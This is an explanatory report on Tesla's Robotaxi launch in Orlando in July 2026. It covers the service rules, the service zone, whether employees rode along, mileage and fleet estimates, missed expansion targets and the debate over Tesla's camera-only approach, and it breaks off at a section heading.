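# Tesla's Robotaxi launch in Orlando

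## What Tesla started in Orlando in July 2026

On July 21, 2026, Tesla opened its Robotaxi ride service in a part of Orlando, Florida, near the city's airport. Riders use a phone app to call a Model Y, a small SUV. The car arrives with nobody at the wheel and takes them to another point within the service zone. Tesla opened a zone in Tampa the same day.

The company announced both in a post on X, "Robotaxi now in Tampa & Orlando!", with a map of each zone. The post came a day before Tesla's second-quarter results. Sriram (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service to Orlando, Tampa*, that investors were watching closely because much of Tesla's market value rests on the hope that driverless rides will become a large business. Tesla had already missed several expansion targets, which Musk said was because the company was going slowly on purpose, with safety testing as the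 main constraint.

Accounts of the launch date differ by a day. *Tesla adds Robotaxi in Tampa and Orlando as Austin stalls* (2026), from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, dated the launch to Monday, July 20. Sriram dated it to Tuesday, which fits better because Electrek also wrote that the launch came the day before Wednesday's earnings report.

### Terms

News reports use the vocabulary of driverless cars loosely, and some of the disagreement about Orlando comes down to what a word covers.

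Robotaxi is the name of Tesla's service, but the lowercase word "robotaxi" means any self-driving taxi. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had been running robotaxis in Orlando since late February, according to WFTV's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Orlando* (2026).

Tesla owners can buy or rent the company's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which will drive their cars anywhere as long as someone sits in the driver's seat and supervises (Attractions Magazine, *Tesla's Robotaxi arrives in Orlando, but there's a catch for visitors*, 2026). Robotaxi cars run a version of the same software that works without anyone in the driver's seat, but only inside a mapped zone.

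That zone is the service area, and the app will not arrange a pickup or drop-off outside it. According to Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, riders see a map of where the cars go when they enter a destination. Tesla can redraw the boundary at any time, so the size of the service area may change after launch.

A safety monitor is a Tesla employee who sits in the car, ready to step in if the software makes a mistake. An unsupervised ride is one with no Tesla employee in the car, though staff may still watch or help remotely. Riders can reach a company representative for support through the car's touchscreen. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars carry a safety driver, who supervises from behind the wheel.

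### Booking and riding

To book, a rider downloads the Robotaxi app, signs in with a Tesla account and enters a destination. The app shows an estimated fare and waiting time, and the rider confirms. FOX 35's *Tesla expands driverless Robotaxi service to Orlando* reports a launch price of $3.25 plus roughly $1 a mile, so a five-mile trip would cost about $8.25.

According to *Robotaxi*, Tesla's guide for riders, the car waits seven minutes at the pickup point, after which Tesla may cancel the ride. The rider checks the license plate against the one in the app, gets in, shuts the door, fastens the seatbelt and taps "Start Ride". During the trip, the rider can change the temperature, seat position or music from the phone or the car's screen. These settings carry over to the next ride, and Tesla owners also get some of the preferences from their own car.

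Tesla Robotaxi passengers may not order a car for somebody else or sit in the driver's seat, according to FOX 13's *Tesla Robotaxi launches driverless ride service in Tampa*. Children from 8 to 17 must ride with an adult. Tesla does not allow younger children or pets, though it has a separate policy for service animals. An earlier version of Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* set a higher minimum age of 13, required a parent's consent for older children, and required riders to be at least 18 to book a car or ride alone.

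Other terms cover tasks a human driver would normally handle. A passenger who wants to get out early taps "Pull Over", and the car stops at the nearest safe place. If the car detects a collision, it should stop in its lane, switch on the hazard lights and connect the passengers to Tesla's support staff through the cabin's microphone and speakers. If nobody in the car answers, Tesla calls 911. These details come from Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*, which describes how the system is designed to behave, not how it has behaved in actual crashes. The guide also lists cleaning charges of $50 for food spills and minor stains, and $150 for smoking or biological waste.

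On the first day, Tesla did not say whether anyone could order a ride or only people it had invited, as Tampa Bay Business & Wealth's *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Tampa* (2026) noted. Tesla had opened its Texas service a year earlier to invited riders only. Later local coverage suggests that the Orlando service was open to everyone. Greenberg, writing in Orlando Weekly three days after the launch, told travelers that they could order a ride through the app and mentioned no invitation. Attractions Magazine, whose staff took a ride, advises readers to download the app, sign up and go to the coverage area.

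### The Orlando zone

The cars operate in a mixed business and residential area just north of Orlando International Airport, around Semoran Boulevard and Lee Vista Boulevard. At launch they did not serve the airport terminals, downtown Orlando, Walt Disney World, Universal Orlando or SeaWorld. These are big omissions in a city that depends largely on tourism, and Attractions Magazine judged that most vacationers were unlikely to come across a Robotaxi. The magazine's November update still reported no announced service to the resorts or the airport.

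The size of the zone is less certain. FOX 35 reported 25 to 45 square miles. Greenberg gave the same range and credited it to Tesla's post on X, but the post contained no figure, only the two city names and the maps. FOX 13 also reported 25 to 45 square miles for Tampa. Two differently shaped zones are unlikely to share such a wide range by coincidence, so the numbers look like a rough reading of the maps, or a stock description of a small launch zone, rather than a measurement. The Orlando zone is probably about 26 square miles, near the bottom of the range. A square of that area would be about five miles on a side, so most trips inside it are short and cheap.

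Tampa's zone is about the same size but centers on downtown, whereas Orlando's avoids the city center. It reaches into Ybor City, Tampa Heights, West Tampa and parts of East Tampa, and leaves out the airport and most of the suburbs. Tesla has not explained why the two zones differ in this way.

Tesla also did not say how many cars it was putting on the road in either city. Electrek said the company rarely does. Without that number, riders cannot tell from the map how long a car will take to arrive, or whether one will come at all.

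### From Austin to Orlando

Tesla gave its first Robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, on June 22, 2025. According to TweakTown's *Tesla Robotaxi service is live in Austin*, Tesla invited well-known online supporters of the company, charged a flat $4.20 fare and kept an employee in each car, with remote operators as further backup. The cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight, avoided airports and could stop service in bad weather.

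The safety monitors stayed for seven months. In December 2025 Musk said that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside, and on January 22, 2026 the company began carrying passengers without an employee aboard, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that only "a few" cars would go unsupervised at first, with their share growing over time, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). For a while, some riders in Austin could therefore still have a Tesla employee in a front seat while others rode without one.

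Dallas and Houston followed on the weekend of April 18, 2026. The Houston launch resembles Orlando's in some ways. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) put the first zone at roughly 24 square miles, in suburbs nearly 14 miles northwest of downtown, and noted that rival companies had not begun in the suburbs. Anyone in that zone with the app could ride, so Houston riders did not need the invitations Tesla had used in Austin.

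Tesla next launched Robotaxi in Miami, on Friday, July 3. Miami was the service's first market outside Texas, according to The News International's *Tesla launches 'Robotaxi' Service in Miami, expanding beyond Texas* (2026). Tesla launched the service in Orlando and Tampa on July 21.

Reports from that week give different counts of the cities with Robotaxi service. Greenberg called Orlando one of six cities in the rollout: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando. FOX 35 wrote that Orlando had joined seven cities nationwide where people could call a fully autonomous car, "alongside competitors like Waymo". Seven cannot be the total for all companies, since Waymo alone was already in more than ten American cities. The seventh is probably the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla has offered rides since July 2025 with a safety driver in each car. The business site Pulse 2.0 counted six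 operating markets and mentioned supervised testing in the Bay Area separately. Six is the right count of places where Tesla offered rides without a driver at the wheel. A count of seven is defensible if it includes everywhere the Robotaxi app would fetch a car of any kind, but the Bay Area cars do not fit FOX 35's description of them as fully autonomous.

Both counts are now out of date. Tesla added Fort Worth on November 2 and San Antonio on November 9, bringing the driverless markets to eight, and moved all eight to 24-hour service on November 12. Riders in Austin and Dallas may also get a Cybercab, a two-seat car that Tesla built for driverless service, without a steering wheel or pedals. Miami is due to get the Cybercab on December 10, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Orlando riders still get the Model Y. Attractions Magazine staff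 photographed a Cybercab on Interstate 4 near Walt Disney World in early November, but it carried manufacturer plates, and Tesla has not confirmed any Cybercab passenger service there.

### Whether an employee rode along

Launch-day coverage did not settle whether the Orlando cars had a Tesla employee on board. Electrek wrote that the markets Tesla had opened beyond Austin in 2026 typically started with an employee monitoring from inside the car, and that there was "no sign Florida is different". Enthusiast sites that listed Tesla's markets the same week classed Orlando as offering only unsupervised rides.

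Much of the local reporting leaves unclear whether an employee rides in the cars as a monitor. WFTV reported that the cars operate without a driver behind the wheel, and FOX 35 and FOX 13 both called the service driverless. Those descriptions would also be true of a car with an employee monitoring it from the front passenger seat, because the driver's seat would be empty.

Electrek inferred its statement from earlier launches, not from a sighting of an employee in an Orlando car. The Miami launch should count most, because it took place in the same state less than three weeks earlier. The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor* reports that Tesla started there without monitors. This suggests that Tesla may have been treating Florida differently from its earlier markets, which is evidence against Electrek's inference.

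*The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* (Kothari, November 19) lists Orlando among the cities Tesla was serving. It mentions supervising drivers only in the Bay Area and attributes them to California's rules. This is good evidence that Tesla's Orlando cars had no monitors on board in November, but weaker evidence for July, since Tesla could have started with monitors and removed them within weeks.

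Orlando's rides were therefore probably unsupervised from the first day. However, the label "unsupervised" applies to a whole market, and some cars in that market may still carry monitors, as they did in Austin after January. Without knowing how many cars ran in Orlando or who was in them, nobody outside Tesla can rule out that a few early rides had an employee aboard.

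## The case that the launch is real progress

Tesla's case for the Orlando launch rests more on whether an employee is in the car than on how many rides the city gets. An employee must be paid for every hour on the road, much like an ordinary taxi driver, but can catch the software's mistakes. Removing the employee removes both the wage and the safeguard. If the software can drive without that safeguard in several cities, the argument goes, expansion is mostly a matter of building and deploying more cars, and Tesla already builds them by the hundred thousand.

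### The argument

Tesla has a strong reason to be careful about removing its monitors. Musk told analysts on the July 22 earnings call that if a Robotaxi injured even one person, the story would make headlines worldwide and regulators would clamp down at once (CleanTechnica's *Tesla Launches Robotaxi in Tampa & Orlando* quotes his answer at length). If Tesla expects this and still sends out cars with no employee inside, it must trust its software a good deal, though that trust could be misplaced and remote staff can still help the cars.

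Tesla also seems to be finding it easier to start unsupervised rides in new cities. Austin had seven months of monitored rides first, but Tesla (2026) reported unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in the same month that the service opened there. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published the day after the Orlando launch, classed Orlando as "Ramping Unsupervised" and dated the first unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa to July. That makes it more likely that Orlando's cars ran without monitors from the start. The monitored phase has shrunk from seven months to a few weeks or less, which suggests that not every city needs a long one.

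Tesla also expects the same software to work in every city. In April, Musk said planned improvements to FSD would make unsupervised driving available anywhere in the world that allows it, according to EVwire's *tesla tsla q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* (2026). The hardware is meant to be uniform too. Robotaxis use cameras and no lidar, so a Model Y in the fleet is close to the one Tesla sells. On the October earnings call, Elluswamy said the Cybercab and the Model Y run the same software and the first customer-owned cars could join the Robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027, according to Su Yang's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (2026) for the Chinese news site Tencent.

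Tesla appears to have ample capacity to build cars for the service. It made about 443,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars in the second quarter, and it puts the installed capacity of its Cybercab line in Texas at more than 125,000 a year, or about 340 a day. At the time of the Orlando launch, analysts thought the whole Robotaxi fleet numbered in the dozens, so one day's output at full capacity would have made it several times larger. Tesla warns that installed capacity is not the current production rate, and the line had only just started up. But by October, every Cybercab from the Texas factory was going into Tesla's own fleet, and Musk said the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold in about a month.

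Tesla executives also predicted on the July call that rider demand would far exceed supply, and they named reliability as the key to expansion, according to the summary in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). By this account, Tesla has the cars and customers it needs and could grow very fast once it considers the software proven.

Many shareholders have bought Tesla stock expecting that outcome. In July it traded at more than 166 times the company's expected earnings, far above the multiples for other carmakers or the big technology companies, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News. That price is hard to justify from car sales, and investors betting on driverless rides will care more about whether the software transfers to Orlando than about the fares Tesla collects there.

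### What Musk and Elluswamy said in July

Analysts on the call pressed the company on its pace. Colin Langan of Wells Fargo asked why the fleet still had dozens of vehicles rather than hundreds.

Musk answered that safety limits how fast the service can grow. Tesla wanted to expand "as fast as possible" but "without harm to anyone", and ideally without running over even a pet. He also said miles driven were rising by more than 10% a week, according to the transcript from AllMind. At 10% a week, mileage would double in a little over seven weeks and grow about 140-fold in a year.

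Elluswamy disputed that the number of cars was the right measure, since even a few can cover many miles. Elluswamy said the growth in miles was "literally exponential" but still early in the curve, which made it hard for outsiders to grasp. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage each period, so the increases look small for a long time and then become very large.

Elluswamy also said Tesla was opening new cities, instead of first filling Austin with cars, to prove to itself and others that its software works in many places without much effort in each. This is the best available defense of a small Orlando fleet. A few cars make a poor taxi service, but they may be enough to find out whether the software can handle Florida roads. How much Tesla learns depends on which roads it picks, however, and success around Semoran Boulevard is weaker evidence that the software generalizes than success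 downtown would be.

The answers did not reassure investors. Tesla's shares were down 13% the following afternoon, and Barclays analysts wrote that the company still had to show its robotaxi capabilities were "inflecting", meaning growth was turning sharply upward. That can be checked against the mileage figures since then.

### Counting the miles

On the July call, Tesla said paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles with Robotaxi, including 380,000 miles (about 15%) with no monitor in the car. An employee was on board for the rest.

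The 15% figure is correct only if both totals count the same kind of driving. Tesla's chart of the larger total covers only paid miles. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) described the smaller, unsupervised total as miles the fleet had logged, which might include trips without a passenger. If it does, the unsupervised share of paid miles was below 15%.

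Tesla gave its next figure on September 3 at an event in Austin for the Cybercab, saying the fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*; James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Su put the total at close to 3.2 million kilometers, or 2 million miles, by the end of September and described this as eightfold growth on the previous quarter.

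The claimed eightfold increase and the rise from 380,000 to 2 million, which is only about fivefold, are probably measured from different dates. Tesla gave the 380,000 figure three weeks into the third quarter, whereas the previous quarter ended on June 30. An eighth of 2 million is 250,000, which is a believable total for the end of June. Going from 250,000 to 380,000 in 22 days takes growth of about 14% a week, in line with Musk's "more than 10%". "Eightfold" could also refer to the miles driven within each quarter, which would give a similar total for the end of June because the fleet probably drove few unsupervised miles before April.

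In its first Robotaxi safety report, published in October, Tesla gave a total of 4.99 million kilometers (about 3.1 million miles) up to October 18, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). That article is a short machine-written brief and includes California, where the cars have safety drivers, so the figure needs checking. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's driverless cars had covered 558,000 miles in their best week, around the same date. Two and a half weeks at somewhat less than that pace would raise the total from 2 million to about 3.1 million miles, so the DoNews figure could plausibly cover unsupervised miles alone.

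Tesla's newest figure, announced on December 2, is much larger, at 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari pointed out that the company did not make clear whether this includes supervised rides, or testing on public roads before paid rides began.

The table below shows what these totals imply. The last column assumes each car drives 200 miles a day, or roughly 18 hours at an average of 11 miles an hour, including stops and waiting.

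| Date (2026) | Total unsupervised miles | Average miles a day since the previous date | Cars needed at 200 miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | about 250,000 (estimate) | | |
| July 22 | 380,000 | 5,900 | 30 |
| September 3 | 1 million | 14,400 | 72 |
| September 30 | 2 million | 37,000 | 185 |
| October 18 | 3.1 million | 61,000 | 306 |
| December 2 | 10 million (may include supervised miles) | 153,000 | 767 |

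From July 22 on, the total grew by 17% to 20% a week in every interval, doubling about every four weeks. Elluswamy's description of the curve was accurate, and the growth rate Musk gave was, if anything, too low. The December figure is doubtful because it may include the 2.1 million supervised miles that Tesla reported in July. If so, the unsupervised total is at most 7.9 million miles, and growth since mid-October slowed slightly to about 16% a week, which is still very fast.

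### From miles to cars

The estimates of fleet size are much shakier than the mileage. Between July 22 and the end of September the cars added about 1.6 million miles. Over those 70 days that is 23,000 miles a day, the work of about 115 cars at 200 miles each. (Spreading the same miles over the whole quarter gives 17,600 a day and 88 cars, but this is too low, because the 380,000 miles already included the first three weeks of July.)

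This estimate of the number of cars depends on the assumption that each one drives 200 miles a day. At 100 miles a day, the same mileage would take about 230 cars, and at 300 it would take fewer than 80. Tesla's move to 24-hour service in November probably raised the daily distance per car, so part of the growth since then may have come from longer hours rather than more cars.

The fleet estimate also depends on empty driving, because Tesla has not explained whether its unsupervised totals include trips to pick up the next passenger. If the totals include only miles with a rider aboard, and 40% of a car's driving is empty, then each car adds 120 miles a day and the autumn fleet was nearer 190 cars. If they include all miles, the estimate of 115 cars stands, but riders were aboard for only part of the 1.6 million miles.

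An average also hides growth within the period. The fleet at the end of September must have been well above 115 cars, since daily mileage that month was more than twice the August figure. For December, a crowd-sourced tracker counts more than 1,300 vehicles, compared with the 767 implied by the mileage. The gap could mean that cars drive less than 200 miles a day, that many stand idle, or that the tracker includes Bay Area cars with safety drivers.

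### Whether the curve can continue

Austin offers the best evidence that it can. In the week ending October 18, Tesla reported 438,000 miles there with no monitor aboard, up 30% on the week before. Waymo had averaged about 406,000 miles a week in the city from April to June. Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert objected that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average over three months. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the same period, about seven times Tesla's best national week. Still, after nine months, Tesla's unsupervised service in Austin had reached the weekly mileage that Waymo, the market leader, was averaging there a few months earlier.

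Kothari makes a similar comparison over a longer span. Waymo needed ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles and one more year for the next 10 million, whereas Tesla reached 10 million within 18 months of its first Robotaxi ride. The comparison favors Tesla because it includes Waymo's testing miles but not Tesla's. Waymo passed 10 million by early 2020, and its count of rider-only miles begins that year, so its first 10 million must have been largely testing. Tesla did its equivalent testing in customers' cars, with the owners supervising. Waymo's history does support the general idea that driverless mileage can grow slowly for years and then increase rapidly.

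The mileage curve is hard to extrapolate because it tracks how quickly Tesla adds cars and hours and doesn't directly measure how good the software is. Doubling a fleet of 30 takes only 30 more cars. Another 26 weeks of growth at 18% a week would multiply weekly mileage by 74. From a base of one million miles a week, that would require about 53,000 cars, most of what the Cybercab line could build in half a year at full installed capacity. The factory, the depots, the regulators or the demand for rides would probably limit growth before then.

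The software might also fail as the fleet grows. Rare failures show up only over many miles, so a larger fleet will encounter more of them. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Waymo called trying to turn a driver-assistance system into a fully self-driving one a "false summit", a point that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber reaches it. Waymo is a competitor and did not name Tesla, but the warning closely fits Tesla's strategy. In November, the newsletter writer Motorhead argued from federal crash reports that Robotaxi crashes were rising faster than miles driven (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). If that holds up, Tesla may have to slow its expansion long before it runs out of cars.

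The growth has also been concentrated in Austin, which accounted for 438,000 of the 558,000 miles in Tesla's best October week. Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando shared the other 120,000. That is an average of 24,000 miles per city, or about 17 cars each if a car drives 200 miles a day, though Orlando's figure may be higher or lower. Three months after the Florida launches, Tesla had grown quickly in Austin, the city it knew best, but not yet elsewhere.

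Tesla replies that it launches in new cities to prove that its software works generally, and that volume will come later. In October, an analyst asked when growth of about 15% a week would matter to the company's results, and Taneja, the finance chief, answered in terms of exponential growth and pointed to 2027. Tesla's argument deserves consideration because mileage since July has so far grown as Elluswamy said it would. The argument implies that Orlando will follow Austin's path, and a sharp rise in Orlando's weekly miles would be the clearest sign of this.

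## The case that the rollout has fallen behind

Critics compare the Orlando launch with Tesla's earlier targets. A year after promising service for half the country, the company opened a zone of perhaps 26 square miles near an airport, with an unknown and probably very small number of cars. The missed targets are documented, but the fleet is harder to count and has grown a great deal since July.

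### Targets and results

In July 2025, Musk said the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and reach half the US population by the end of that year, according to the Reuters report carried by CTV News. In January 2026, Tesla gave investors a more modest list of seven metro areas to open by the end of June. Its target for the end of 2026 was "a dozen or so states".

| Target | Made | Due | Result |
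|---|---|---|---|
| Service for half the US population | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed: rides only in Austin and the Bay Area, with an employee in the car |
| Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas | January 2026 | End of June 2026 | Missed: two open on time, five by July 21, apparently still five in early December |
| "A dozen or so states" | First half of 2026 | End of 2026 | Two states in early December |

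Tesla fell far short of its population target. Austin and the Bay Area together hold about 3% of Americans. Even now, the metro areas of Tesla's eight driverless markets hold roughly 34 million people, a tenth of the country, and many of them live outside the service areas. According to *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026), the San Antonio zone, the largest Tesla has launched with, covers only about half of that metro area's residents.

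Tesla came closer to meeting its seven-city target. Only Dallas and Houston opened by the deadline. Reuters counted three of the seven cities before the Orlando and Tampa launches, but the third, Miami, opened late, on July 3. Orlando and Tampa were 21 days late. That is a minor delay for a plan announced five months ahead, and critics would have had little to criticize if Orlando had been the only late city.

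Phoenix and Las Vegas are more than five months late. CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026) reported that in late October Tesla was still announcing both as future markets, along with San Antonio and Jacksonville. San Antonio has since opened, but Kothari's November 19 list of cities with service included neither Phoenix nor Las Vegas, and Kothari's December 2 article on the expansion reports no opening in either.

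Las Vegas is the more awkward case for Tesla. News of its application for a Nevada permit came on June 9, only three weeks before the service was due to start. On August 19, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) reported that the state had allowed just 10 cars, with a speed cap of 45 mph and no airport pickups. The next day, the Nevada Transportation Authority approved up to 5,000 Tesla cars for the first year, and up to 1,000 for Waymo, according to *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026). The 10-car limit may be part of a separate permission and still apply to Tesla. But Waymo, approved at the same meeting, opened to the public in Las Vegas 25 days later.

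Tesla will almost certainly miss its target for states. Five of its eight driverless markets are in Texas and three are in Florida. California would be a third state only if the Bay Area's supervised cars counted. If Phoenix and Las Vegas both opened before New Year, Tesla would have driverless service in four states. Opening in Jacksonville wouldn't change that number, because Tesla already has driverless service in Florida.

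Waymo has opened more new cities than Tesla in 2026, but by mid-September it had met a smaller share of its plan. In February, Waymo served six US metro areas and planned to enter 20 new cities during the year, while Tesla planned to enter seven new areas (Fortune, 2026). Las Vegas was Waymo's 16th metro area, according to *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026). Waymo had therefore added about ten by mid-September, half its goal, with three and a half months left, so it may miss its target too. Tesla had added five of its seven.

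Tesla's executives have also changed how they describe the task. Before the Austin launch, Musk called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. On the July 2026 call, Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said Tesla was expanding city by city because the rules differ. Critics saw this as a concession that Waymo's slower method had been necessary.

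### The fleet in July

Electrek's *Tesla adds Robotaxi in Tampa and Orlando* (2026) made the sharpest criticism of the Florida launches. It used community tracking to count about 17 active unsupervised cars in Austin and four in Dallas. Austin's count had fallen from a peak of roughly 25 in late April, even though Tesla had expanded the service area to the whole metro area in June.

Electrek argued that if Tesla were ready to grow, it would first fill Austin with cars, because it had a year of experience there, its most data and its largest approved zone. Opening another city takes little work, Electrek wrote: "It's a map edit and a tweet." It concluded that Tesla was expanding its map because it could not yet expand its fleet.

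The total of 21 cars was probably too low, because it leaves out Houston and Miami, where Tesla was also giving unsupervised rides. Covering the unsupervised mileage Tesla reported for July would take about 30 cars driving 200 miles a day each. With only 21 cars, each would have had to average about 280 miles a day, which is a lot for city driving with stops. But a fleet of 30 or 40 would still have been tiny for six cities, and Electrek's argument is just as strong with those numbers.

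At the time, Waymo had roughly 3,000 driverless vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 24 rides per vehicle per day. If Tesla's 21 cars had been equally busy, they would have given about 3,500 rides a week, less than 1% of Waymo's total.

### How outsiders count the cars

Tesla rarely publishes fleet numbers, so most public counts come from Robotaxi Tracker, a website and phone app. Riders log the cars they travel in or let the app sync their trips automatically, and leaderboards rank the top contributors. The site takes its mileage figures from the companies' own reports. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026, according to *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'* (Lambert, 2026).

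This kind of count misses every car that no contributor has ridden in. Suppose a city has 100 cars and the app assigns them at random. After 20 logged rides, contributors will have recorded about 18 different cars. After 100 rides they will have recorded about 63, and finding nearly all of them takes around 500. A count of 18 could therefore mean 18 cars with many logged rides or 100 cars with few. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often the same cars recur, which a headline total does not show.

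Counts of "active" cars are the least reliable, because they restart every few days. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported on September 22 that the tracker had found only eight active cars in Austin in the previous seven days. The whole fleet must have been larger, because Tesla's unsupervised cars were averaging about 37,000 miles a day nationally that month. If Austin accounted for even a quarter of this, eight cars would each have had to drive more than 1,100 miles a day, or about 48 mph around the clock.

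Either Tesla's mileage figure was far off or the tracker missed most of the cars, and the second is much more likely. Condon of the Associated Press reported in *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* that Musk had put dozens of Cybercabs on Austin's streets on September 3. Enthusiasts probably rushed to ride in them and log them, then lost interest. The July count is more reliable because it roughly agrees with the mileage, but the September error is a good reason not to read much into the apparent decline from 25 cars to 17.

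The tracker can also count too many cars. A running total of every car ever seen may include vehicles that Tesla has since withdrawn, and a total for the whole Robotaxi service includes Bay Area cars with safety drivers.

### The counts since July

Texas keeps a register of driverless vehicles, which provides a second way to count. Tesla added 200 Cybercabs on November 17, bringing its total in the state to 1,507 vehicles, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. However, a registered car may not be carrying passengers, and the register does not list the city where each car operates.

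*Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that Tesla had registered that many Cybercabs in the state by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Part of the gap is due to delay, since Tesla registered 285 of the cars on November 26, three days before the article appeared, and riders had little chance to see them. The number of working Cybercabs was probably between the two figures.

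Schock cited a tracker count of 666 driverless Teslas across the whole network on November 9, compared with more than 4,000 for Waymo. Kothari reported the latest count, 1,300 or more Teslas, on December 2, but it may include supervised cars and so may not be comparable with the earlier one.

Electrek's complaint that the fleet was not growing was fair in July but is now out of date. Even on the lower figure, Tesla went from a few dozen driverless cars to 666 in under four months. Waymo's fleet was more than 100 times the size of Tesla's on the July counts and about six times in November. Tesla also put most of its new capacity into Austin, as Electrek said a company ready to grow would do.

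The criticism is still persuasive outside Austin. On October 26, Tesla extended its Houston zone from about 25 square miles in the northwest suburbs to a rocket-shaped corridor reaching downtown and Bellaire. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Robotaxi Tracker had counted only 34 driverless Model Ys to cover it.

No public count exists for Orlando, but the Houston figure allows a rough estimate. In Tesla's best October week, its cars drove about 120,000 unsupervised miles outside Austin. If Houston's 34 cars each drove 200 miles a day, they covered about 48,000 of those. Dallas, Tesla's second-busiest driverless market, probably accounted for at least as many. That leaves no more than about 25,000 miles for Miami, Tampa and Orlando, or about six cars per city. If the cars averaged only 100 miles a day, the same calculation gives up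 to 34 per city. Orlando therefore probably had between a handful and a few dozen cars three months after its launch.

The service area is also smaller than the published maps show. Koby Pierce, a Tesla fan, tested where the app would accept pickups and drop-offs in four Texas cities and found that the usable areas were 22% to 41% smaller than the advertised ones. In Austin, riders could book in 160 of the advertised 273 square miles. The excluded land is often airports, parks and thinly populated areas, so the usable part of the Austin zone still covered 83% of its residents. McKanna went to Houston after the October expansion and found that the app refused pickups at downtown locations well inside the map. Lambert quotes McKanna calling it "by far the most egregious" case, while accepting that other driverless services also publish maps that overstate their coverage. Nobody seems to have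 run the same test in Orlando.

### Analysts and investors

Analysts had noticed the slow expansion before the Florida launches, and several mentioned it in notes ahead of the July results. Langan of Wells Fargo raised the same complaint on the call, asking about a fleet still in the dozens. Barclays said afterwards that Tesla had offered no new expansion targets and "hasn't met previously laid out targets". Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester said Tesla's mileage showed how far ahead Waymo was.

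Tesla's shares fell 13% on July 23, putting them on course for their largest one-day percentage drop in more than a year. They had already lost nearly 17% since January. Reuters wrote that the robotaxi update "likely contributed" to the drop, but investors were also reacting to the rest of Tesla's quarterly results, and nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Robotaxi.

Still, two new cities did not reassure investors enough to outweigh whatever else they disliked in the results. The analysts complained about the number of cars and the missing targets, and Tesla addressed neither complaint when it launched without giving a fleet figure.

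### Whether Tesla opened Orlando for show

Electrek went further, calling the opening of Tampa and Orlando just before earnings "a messaging move, not an operational one" and describing an expansion with so few cars as "for show".

The timing looks deliberate. Tesla announced the cities on the eve of its results, when analysts were complaining about the pace of the rollout, which gave executives something new to point to. Tesla also removed the monitors from some Austin cars on January 22, six days before its January results, and opened Dallas and Houston on the weekend before its April results. Its other big steps in 2026 (Miami, the first Cybercab rides, Fort Worth and San Antonio) came at other times. Three of the seven big steps fell in the week before a quarterly report. Those weeks make up only about 8% of the year, so coincidence is unlikely.

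Tesla may have launched in Orlando close to its earnings call for reasons other than publicity. Companies often set internal deadlines by the financial calendar, and engineers rush to meet them. Orlando also had a public deadline of June 30. Tesla reports about three weeks after a quarter ends, so a launch that missed that deadline by three weeks would fall near the earnings call anyway. Even if Tesla did pick the day for publicity, it could have had good operational reasons to open the city that month. Only internal plans or messages could show whether Tesla would have opened Orlando without an earnings call coming up.

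Tesla's later actions are better evidence of whether the service was real. It kept Orlando open and in November moved it to 24-hour operation along with the other driverless markets. A launch staged only for the July call would not have needed either step. But neither step required many cars, and four months later Tesla still had not said how many it was running in the city.

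## Whether cameras alone can do the job

Tesla and Waymo both carry passengers around Orlando with nobody at the wheel. Tesla's Robotaxis rely on cameras to detect what is around them, while Waymo's cars also use a detailed map, radar, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Waymo considers the extra equipment indispensable, but Tesla disagrees.

"Camera-only" is a slightly loose description of Tesla's cars, which also use navigation maps, readings of their own motion, and microphones, partly to detect sirens. They have no sensor that directly measures the distance to other objects.

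### From sensors to steering

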